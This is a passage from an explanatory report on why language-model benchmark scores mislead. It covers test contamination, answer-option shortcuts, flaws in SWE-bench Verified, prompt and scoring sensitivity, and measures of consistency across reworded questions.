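Memorised test problems are unlikely to explain all of the gap between models' scores on GSM8K and on the newer test. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned fairly low probability to GSM8K. Its developers had trained it with a second model that judged steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on GSM8K solutions without the problems themselves, which would be a form of near-copy recall. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their developers found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

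A model can also have the tested ability even if its training data included the test. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems, which it cannot have memorised, but still solved more than half of them. Mistral's smaller models also scored lower on the new problems, but its largest did not. Mistral seems unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for just that model, so Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

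A rewritten test detects only advantages that don't carry over to the new questions. GSM1k was written to resemble GSM8K, so a shortcut that works on one will usually work on the other. A model can score the same on both and still fail when someone asks for the same calculation in an unfamiliar way.

### Changing the names and numbers

Templates can produce new versions of problems faster than people can write them by hand. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, then generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, accuracy on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the new versions. Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and took the results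 as support for the view that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning.

The accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, varied by more than 12 percentage points between the best and worst of its 50 sets of 100 problems. That sounds like a lot, but chance can produce a gap of this size. If a model had an 80% chance of solving every problem, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems would be

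$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18. Real problems vary in difficulty, which narrows the spread, but a gap of 12 points is not in itself a sign of fragile reasoning. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that many evaluations lack the statistical rigour to support their conclusions.

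Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and a statistical test suited to it. Versions of the same problem are not independent, because a hard problem tends to stay hard when its numbers change. In the fuller form of the test, if $p_{ij}$ is the probability that a model solves version $i$ of problem $j$, then

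$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_{ij} + \beta_2 \gamma_{ij} + u_j$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, $\gamma_{ij}$ measures how large the numbers in the problem are, and $u_j$ lets each problem have its own difficulty. A negative $\beta_1$ means the model does worse on new versions even when the numbers are equally large.

When the analysis left out the term for large numbers, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change. The new versions also had larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight models.

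That weakens the original conclusion considerably, but it doesn't show that the other models had no drop. With only 100 original problems, a real loss of a few points can easily go undetected. The lower scores of 21 of the 25 models on the new versions could still be due to chance, because all the models were tested on the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than the new versions, most models would score lower on the new ones.

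Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models did worse. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble with large numbers. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. All 20 models are fairly old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), so these results are of limited use for judging the leading models of 2026.

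Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether models answer maths word problems out of habit by adding remarks that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such remarks reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65%. The errors are consistent with habit, since a remark of this kind signals a subtraction in most such problems.

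A model that subtracts the five small kiwis could also be acting on a reasonable guess about what the user wants. People don't usually mention that kiwis were small unless it matters, and someone who does may want to leave them out. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs remarks that no sensible reader would think relevant, such as how many kiwis Oliver picked the year before.

### Hiding the question

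An evaluator can look for cues in the answer options by removing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to pick the right answer from the options alone when it was trained on one set of items and tested on others.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
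| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |

Revising a test can add shortcut cues or leave existing ones in place. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU and raised the number of options from four to ten, but a language model wrote the extra wrong options, which may have made them easier to recognise. In the original TruthfulQA, picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. A later version replaced the four options with two, but a small model still scored 83%.

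These figures measure how much the options reveal about the correct answer, not whether a model taking the test in the normal way uses those cues. Without the special training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Even a model that used every cue the trained version found would get only 41% from them, so if it scored 80% on the full test, at least 39 points would have to come from something other than those cues.

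A model that answers correctly without seeing the question can also be using real knowledge. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) considers several explanations. The model may have memorised the item, or it may judge some options likely in themselves, compare the options, or infer the question. If the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, the question is probably about Australia's capital, and a model that picks Canberra on that basis has used a fact about the world. But this doesn't show that it would change its answer if the question were about the largest city instead.

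*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the models saw the answer options but not the question, additional reasoning raised their success only slightly. The written reasoning contained both simple shortcuts and less worrying strategies. This reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not match the process that produced the answer.

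*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, considers how a model gets an item right. Three strong models answer each item without seeing the question, and the toolkit looks for shortcuts by majority vote. Accuracy is slightly lower on the items it flags for shortcuts than on the rest. Models do much better on the full versions of items that they can also solve from the options alone, but many of those items may simply be easy, so the higher scores don't necessarily come from cues.

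### Replacing or removing the options

Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct, also breaks the link between an item and its remembered answer. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made this change to MMLU and to a private set of questions from university entrance subjects. On the English MMLU, models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

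The loss of memorised answers cannot explain the 9% score. A model with nothing else to go on would guess and get about 25%, so this one must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that this option is rarely right, in which case avoiding it would also be a habit. The altered items are also harder in themselves, because the model has to reject every other option, whereas in the original it only had to recognise the right one.

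The evidence for contamination is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. Models also lost about 50% on the private questions, which they could hardly have memorised. The additional loss on MMLU may come from contamination or from other differences between the two tests. If models had memorised the original wording, their losses should also have been smaller on translated questions. But average losses were slightly larger in translation, at 58% compared with 57% on MMLU and 50.2% compared with 49.8% on the private set.

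Replacing the correct option can also spoil a question. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this change to 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark and had a clinician check the results, but only 68 passed. When a question asks for the best next step and the best option is removed, the second-best may become a defensible answer. An evaluator who makes the change automatically will therefore mark some sensible answers wrong.

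On the 68 sound questions, all six models still did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. The two models trained to reason at length before answering lost the least, and in *None of the Others* newer models also tended to lose less. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Answer matching removes the options and has the model write its own answer, which avoids both the cues and the awkward replacement. *Answer Matching* tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check reliably. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with that program was 0.97 for answer matching and 0.26 for multiple choice. Most of the errors in the multiple-choice scores came from problems where the model picked the right option but could not produce the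 answer itself.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% when models had to write their answers instead of choosing from options, and the best model tested scored 60%. The ranking of models also changed, so a buyer who wants free-form answers might choose a different model. Lost cues explain only part of the fall, because producing an answer is harder than recognising one, even for a person who understands the question perfectly. Many questions also make little sense without their options ("Which of these is true?"), and the researchers had to discard more than half of the items to get a fair comparison.

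### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability, was affected by both recall and faulty scoring. It contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and changes the code to fix it. It passes if the changed code satisfies hidden tests, which are small programs that check how the code behaves. The tasks resemble real requests more closely than exam questions do, and three software developers had reviewed each one. But the projects and their fixes are public, and Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, rated its contamination risk as high.

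OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions because of details that the description did not require. One task asked for a program to read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data it expects), and the tests failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked repairs to two other faults.

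The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is more than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives as an earlier estimate. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had been exposed to the tasks. It had GPT-5 prompt three other models over 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit memorised details. Given a short extract from a task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the key lines of the official fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from little more than the task's ID. This is strong evidence of exposure, but a model that can reproduce a fix under repeated prompting may not rely on it when solving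 the task.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that models trained on the problems were more likely to pass because they had information that the descriptions left out.

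The faulty tests and the contamination made each other worse. A programmer who understood the request perfectly but had never seen the official fix would probably fail a task like this, while a model that remembered the fix could pass, so passing is better evidence of recall than of understanding. Evaluators can't correct the total score by subtracting a fixed amount for contamination, because the faulty tests also fail models that did what the description asked. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because it could no longer treat such gains as progress in programming.

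Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review changes that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers would not have accepted many of these changes. Maintainers usually want code that works and fits the rest of the project, and the tests check only part of that.

Leaks during the test are easier to prevent. Epoch AI runs the benchmark without internet access and deletes each project's history after the problem report, so a model can't look up the human solution. These measures don't remove what the model learned in training. OpenAI recommended moving to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model recited a complete fix. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks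 rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

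## How wording and scoring rules change a score

Even when a test has no leaked answers or faulty items, the evaluator's choices about prompt layout, the instructions around each question and the wording of the question itself can each change the score. Researchers often call all these effects "prompt sensitivity", but not all of them bear on whether a model understands its users.

In the airport benchmark, an evaluator could change the layout by writing "QUESTION" instead of "Question" or leaving out a colon. They could change the instruction template by replacing "Choose the correct option" with "Select the best answer from the list", and the question by asking "What's the quickest way to Terminal B?" Passengers write only the question. The evaluator writes the layout and instructions, or the developer does in a finished product. A model could therefore do badly whenever a colon is missing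 and still give good directions however passengers ask for them.

### Layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied layout alone. They treated each part of a prompt as a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a space for the text. A set of rules then generated equivalent layouts by varying the capitals, separators, spacing and numbering, but never the words of the labels. Their tool, FormatSpread, measures how much a model's accuracy on a dataset $D$ varies across layouts $p_1, \ldots, p_n$:

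$$\text{Spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i, D) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i, D)$$

Testing hundreds of layouts on every item would take a lot of computation, so the tool uses half its evaluations on layouts that look likely to be the best and half on those that look likely to be the worst.

Across 53 tasks with ten prompt layouts each, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap for Meta's LLaMA-2 13B was 76 points. In one task, the smaller LLaMA-2 7B had to sort passages by the type of stereotype they contained. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four types would have given 25%, so the layout with colons was leading the model to wrong answers.

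The 76-point spread is an extreme case, and spreads tend to grow as evaluators try more layouts. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 layouts to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks. The median spread is a better guide to what an evaluator will usually see, but even a few points can matter when comparing models. When LLaMA-2 13B or 70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would put the other model ahead by at least two points.

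These models are now old. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to changes in the prompt. But the effect has not disappeared. In one of the paper's examples, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made a model answer incorrectly when asked which animal does not lay eggs.

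In the 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, part of the effect of small prompt edits on accuracy came from the scoring method. When they checked whether a model's reply began with the expected answer, 24% of single small edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points. When they ranked the possible answers by probability, 11% did.

### Rewording the question

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using each question's original wording and five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. The layout, instructions and answer options stayed the same. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

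To test how wording affected scores, Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original than on the mixed versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The researchers describe the drops as significant but don't report their average size.

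The falls could be small. Suppose that a benchmark has 15,000 questions, and that a model gets a fifth of them right under exactly three of the six wordings. The scores on the mixed versions would then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{15{,}000}} \approx 0.002$$

or 0.2 percentage points. A model that lost only half a point would fall clearly outside the normal range, although few users would notice the difference.

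Some of the loss may also come from faulty paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues checked the paraphrases indirectly and left manual checks to future work. When they added the paraphrases in reverse order, they got nearly the same pattern of answers, and average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. This suggests that the paraphrases were about equally hard, but all five could still have lost the same detail from the original. The researchers also took it as a good sign that models gave more distinct answers with more paraphrases, but adding paraphrases can never lower the number of distinct answers.

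The results on HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, are open to doubt for a reason specific to that benchmark. In each item, a model chooses the best continuation of a short text. GPT-4o mini had instructions to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", and a completed fragment may no longer lead into the correct continuation.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of paraphrases with those of typos, stray characters and added context. It also checked more directly whether its changes preserved meaning. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and three experts also reviewed the kinds most likely to damage the meaning, such as typos and deleted words. All the crucial information remained in 99.8% of the judged cases. The table shows the percentage-point loss in accuracy from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over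 six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Apart from GPT-5, these models lost less than a point from paraphrasing, which is consistent with the many small falls Lunardi and colleagues found. Changes to individual words lowered scores much more. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrases may be easy for other models because the language is more standard. Airport passengers are more likely to send typos than polished paraphrases, so the first column may be closer to their experience than the last.

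The two studies' findings about rankings can both be true. Lunardi and colleagues found that the order of the models changed little, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.9 on every benchmark. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The 34 models in the first study had average scores from 24% to 87%, and models that far apart rarely change places. Even so, a tau of 0.9 would allow about 28 of their 561 pairs to swap. The 63% includes every case in which any two models swapped, even if their scores were almost the same.

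### Instructions and the scoring rule

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, tested open models with ten instruction templates. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points depending on the model, even without the template that told models they "must reply with only a single letter", which sharply lowered every model's score. The researchers call the drop curious. The instruction may have discouraged models from working through a problem before answering, in which case it changed the task as well as the wording.

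Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to templates comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and scored most of the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the first, more rigid method compared the probabilities of the answer options. In the second, the model wrote a reply and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the reference answer.

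On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the rigid method, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. When a model judged the answers instead, the average was about 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005. The low scores under the rigid method probably don't reflect a lack of science knowledge, since the model's written answers were mostly correct under the same templates. A likely explanation is that some templates lead the model to begin with words such as "The correct answer is", so the probabilities of the options at the very start of the reply are a poor guide to which one it would choose.

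The ranking of four open models also became more stable when Gemini judged the answers. On ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini made little difference. A language model is not always necessary as the judge. On the MATH benchmark, rankings were as stable when Hua and colleagues instead used a program that recognises different ways of writing the same expression.

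Better scoring only partly fixed the problem on GPQA Diamond, where the rank correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.50 is a rough figure, but it doesn't show a stable ranking.

Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and not the questions, so their results don't contradict those on paraphrased questions. But their results are a reason to re-examine how Lunardi and colleagues scored their models. Lunardi and colleagues asked for an option number and took the single most probable next token as the answer. The six weakest models in their study had nearly identical scores on every benchmark, always close to 25%. A model that chose the same number every time would also score about 25%, so these scores may reflect the answer format more than what the models knew.

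When evaluators score answer options by probability, the wording of the options also affects the score. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on English text and another on the same text after translation into Spanish and back. The two texts contained nearly the same information in different words, but the first model scored 72.3% on a set of easier science questions and the second scored 70.0%. On HellaSwag, the gap was 4.4 points.

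Their method, ParaEval, gives each option up to six wordings and counts only the most probable one. If $a_i^{(j)}$ is wording $j$ of option $i$ and $q$ is the question, the model's answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \max_j \log P\left(a_i^{(j)} \mid q\right)$$

With this rule, the two models scored 70.4% and 70.3% on the science questions, and the gap on HellaSwag reversed, to 1.3 points. The rule also narrowed the gap between English and Spanish models trained on the same material, and between the English and Spanish scores of open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

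Janeiro and colleagues also tried rewording only the correct option, which raised accuracy on science questions by 8 to 14 points. They interpret the gain as knowledge that the usual wording had hidden. But choosing the most probable of several wordings for only the correct option gives it an unfair advantage. When every option got the same treatment, the English model's accuracy on the easier science questions fell slightly. This fairer test suggests that option wording distorts comparisons between models more than it hides their knowledge.

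### A right answer in the wrong form

A lenient judge can also hide failures. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. Each reply had to be in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and contain the category, a short quotation and a list of three key phrases. They wrote four versions of the instructions with identical requirements.

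Qwen2.5 7B chose the same category under the first two versions for 94% of the items, but the share of its replies that met every requirement fell from 50.3% to 0.7%. In one case, it correctly labelled a story about golf's Ryder Cup as sports under both versions, but under the second it wrote the key phrases one after another without putting them in a list, which made the JSON invalid.

Chance does not explain the drop. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the first version three times, the model chose the same category every time for 98% of the items, and its replies were consistent in whether they met the requirements for 91%. Another model, Olmo-3 7B, chose a consistent category for only 34% of the items even when the instructions did not change, so the low match between its categories across versions (20–35%) is not clear evidence that it is more sensitive to wording.

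Changes in wording would barely affect Qwen2.5's score if only the category counted, but the score would collapse if valid JSON were required. The right scoring rule depends on what the user wants. If someone asks for valid JSON so they can feed the reply into another program, a model that breaks the format has not done what they wanted. A passenger who asks for directions doesn't care whether the reply is a single letter, so marking a clear answer wrong for its format would give an airport no useful information.

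### When gains and losses cancel

Stable average scores can hide changes on individual questions. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, some were right and some were wrong, although the average scores barely moved. The share of questions with consistent results ranged from 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to 52% on GPQA Diamond.

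Averages can stay still because a wording that spoils some answers may repair others. Suppose two models answer 100 questions under two wordings:

| | Steady model | Unsteady model |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both wordings | 80 | 70 |
| Right only under the first | 0 | 10 |
| Right only under the second | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong under both | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy under the first wording | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy under the second wording | 80% | 80% |
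| Questions whose result changes | 0 | 20 |

If $L$ questions go from right to wrong and $G$ go from wrong to right, accuracy over $n$ questions changes by $(G-L)/n$, while the share of questions affected is $(G+L)/n$, so gains and losses can cancel out. In a technical report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, for example, replacing "Please" with "I order" changed GPT-4o models' accuracy on some individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the differences balanced out overall.

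High accuracy limits how many answers can change between right and wrong without changing the score. If a model scores 98% under two wordings of the same questions, at most 4% of the questions can change this way. At 80%, the limit is 40%.

The 27% figure includes every question with even one different result in twelve. Two templates picked at random would disagree much less often. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the agreement measure that Hua and colleagues report implies that two templates would disagree on about 4% of questions, if the model's accuracy on the sample was close to its overall 90%.

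A model's answers can change even when the wording doesn't. Nalbandyan and colleagues ran the same prompts five times with different random seeds, which control the sampling of tokens. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro varied by only 2.3 points, but the model gave the same answer in all five runs for just 37.9% of the questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared reordering the answer options with repeating the same prompt. Reordering clearly changed the answers more often for only one model, gpt-6-luna.

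An evaluator therefore has to subtract this background variation, as Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions, and asked each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the share of correct answers to question $i$, then

$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

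Because this formula ignores the direction of each change, gains and losses cannot cancel out. Random variation alone would make the result positive, so the researchers estimated how large it would be if the extra text had no effect and subtracted that estimate.

On MMLU-Pro, the gibberish text lowered gpt-5.4's accuracy by 2.1 points, but its instability was 4.6 points, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 26.2 points. The newer gpt-5.5 was steadier. Its overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points, its instability was 2.4 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 10.0 points. On GPQA Diamond, Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points overall but 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. Real web pages and earlier questions from the same test also made gpt-5.4 unstable, so the effect does not depend on the text being gibberish.

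The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was zero. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected than clear ones. A developer would therefore have trouble finding the affected questions by reading the test, and would have to look for them again after switching models.

Many of these changes do not seem to involve misreading the question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used a language model to classify gpt-5.4's new errors on the MMLU-Pro questions that changed most. About 62% were calculation errors, and only 6% came from solving the wrong problem. Letting gpt-5.4 reason for longer removed most of the calculation errors and made it steadier overall, but solving the wrong problem was still common among the remaining failures. Evaluators interested in intent should therefore check what went wrong in each answer as well as count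 how many answers changed.

### Which uses of a score survive

Benchmark scores are most reliable for ranking models when the scores are far apart. A buyer can safely conclude that a model with 85% is better at a benchmark's questions than one with 60%, provided that the scoring rule identifies both models' answers correctly. Small leads are much less reliable. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B and 70B could score 70.5% and 69.5% on MMLU-Pro, or 75% and 63%, depending on the order of the answer options. A buyer choosing between models with close scores would need to test both with the same set of wordings and orders.

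A single score is a weaker guide to a model's absolute ability. Gemma-2 could score 25% or 90% on the same science questions, and only the higher figure fairly reflected what it could answer. Checking a sample of the scored answers by hand would have exposed the error. To account for wording, an evaluator has to decide which ability to measure. ParaEval counts the most favourable wording of each answer because it tests whether a model has the knowledge in any form. An airport would care more about average accuracy across the wordings passengers use, including typos, and perhaps about accuracy on the worst wording.

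One person's experience is the hardest to predict. If passengers were equally likely to use either wording in the example above, the unsteady model would still give 80% of them the right answer. But for 20 of the 100 questions, whether the answer was right would depend on the wording. A wheelchair user who asks only about lifts might always get a wrong answer if the lift questions are among the ten that the model gets wrong only in that passenger's usual wording. Because accuracy is the same under both wordings, an evaluator can find such cases only by comparing the two answers to each question.

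## Consistency across reworded and closely related requests

The steady and unsteady models each got 80 of their 100 questions right with each wording. The steady model's two answers to a question were always both right or both wrong, but the unsteady model got 20 questions right with one wording and wrong with the other. Researchers have proposed several measures of this consistency. Some measures compare only paraphrases of one request, while others also include requests that ask for slightly different things. The measures also differ in whether a model gets credit for being wrong every time.

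### Two wordings of one problem

In *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (2024), Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger compare testing a model with giving a child a word problem whose answer is 7 + 7. A child who gets it wrong may have misunderstood the story or may be unable to add. If the child succeeds after the teacher rewords the story, the child probably misunderstood it the first time.

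Their measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the chance that a model's answers to two paraphrases of the same problem are both right or both wrong. Let $\theta$ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model answers correctly. If an evaluator draws two paraphrases at random, both answers are right with probability $\theta^2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-\theta)^2$. These add up to

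$$\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2 = 1 - 2\theta(1-\theta)$$

and averaging over all the problems gives

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - 2\,E[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

Suppose that three models each answer 100 problems in five wordings, and that all three have an accuracy of 80%:

| Pattern of answers | Accuracy | Consistency | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 problems always right, 20 always wrong | 80% | 1.00 | 0% |
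| 50 problems always right, 50 right in three wordings of five | 80% | 0.76 | 75% |
| All 100 problems right in four wordings of five | 80% | 0.68 | 100% |

The last row shows the lowest consistency possible at this accuracy. A model with accuracy $A$ has a consistency of at least $1 - 2A(1-A)$, a minimum reached when every problem has the same success rate. The last column shows the variance within problems, $E[\theta(1-\theta)]$, as a fraction of the total variance of the marks, $A(1-A)$.

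The formula allows the same paraphrase to be drawn twice, which makes models look slightly more consistent. If a model answers four of five wordings correctly, its results match in only 6 of the 10 possible pairs of different wordings, a consistency of 0.60. Srikanth and colleagues had seven or eight paraphrases for most problems, so without repeats a reported consistency of 0.90 would fall only to about 0.89.

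When a model samples its answers, chance also lowers its consistency. A model with an 80% chance of success on every attempt, regardless of wording, has a consistency score of 0.68.

Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 problems about everyday inference. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball down an alley, and the model has to decide whether the sentence "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" makes it more or less likely that she gets a strike. A paraphrase had to keep the answer the same but could add small details, so "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon".

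The most accurate model, RoBERTa, had a consistency of about 0.9. RoBERTa is now very old, but its results still support Romanou and colleagues' suggestion that machine-written paraphrases are easy for models. On three of the four sets of problems, it was less consistent across paraphrases written by people than across those written by language models. The machine-written paraphrases stayed closer to the original words and grammar.

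The other result concerns shortcut cues, which a paraphrase can remove. Srikanth and colleagues trained a model that saw only the sentence about the gutter, or its equivalent in other problems, and assumed that a problem probably had a cue if this model got it right. On the problems that probably had no cue, RoBERTa's consistency was still only 0.84 to 0.94, so reliance on cues can't fully explain its inconsistency.

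Any test with paraphrases assumes that the two wordings mean the same thing to the model. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, illustrate this with the philosopher Gottlob Frege's example of "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both name Venus. Someone who does not know this may answer questions about the two differently without misunderstanding either question. Ohmer and colleagues therefore had the model write its own paraphrases and translations, so that conflicting answers would be inconsistent by its own standard. They found many such conflicts in GPT-3.5, even on simple facts, though a poor translation can also cause a conflict, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

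### Theorems that a model already gets right

Accuracy and consistency are hard to separate because a model that makes more mistakes has more chances to be inconsistent. Thomas and Thomas (2026) try to remove this effect in *FormInv*. They took theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and had GPT-4o reword them in up to eight ways. One kind of rewording turns "$\sqrt{x} \geq 0$" into "$0 \leq \sqrt{x}$", and another replaces "prime" with its definition. Nine models then classified each statement as true or false.

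Rewording a very simple question sometimes changed the answer. GPT-4o correctly said that every natural number divides zero, but it said no when asked "Does zero have every natural number as a divisor?"

On the first 50 theorems, the share that a model got right in every wording ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3. Their accuracy on individual statements was much closer, at 86.0% and 96.4%. Most of the wider gap is expected, because small differences in accuracy compound when a model must get every wording right. With about seven statements per theorem and independent failures, the two models would get a whole theorem right about $0.86^7 \approx 35\%$ and $0.964^7 \approx 77\%$ of the time.

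As a check, Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's right and wrong marks among all the statements 10,000 times. The gap in consistency between the best and worst models was 40.3 points in the shuffled data, larger than the real gap of 32. Actual consistency was on average about nine points higher than in the shuffled data, because a model that failed one wording of a theorem was more likely to fail others.

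Their alternative is the conditional inconsistency rate. It looks only at theorems that a model gets right in the original wording:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\text{theorems right as first worded but wrong in at least one rewording}}{\text{theorems right as first worded}}$$

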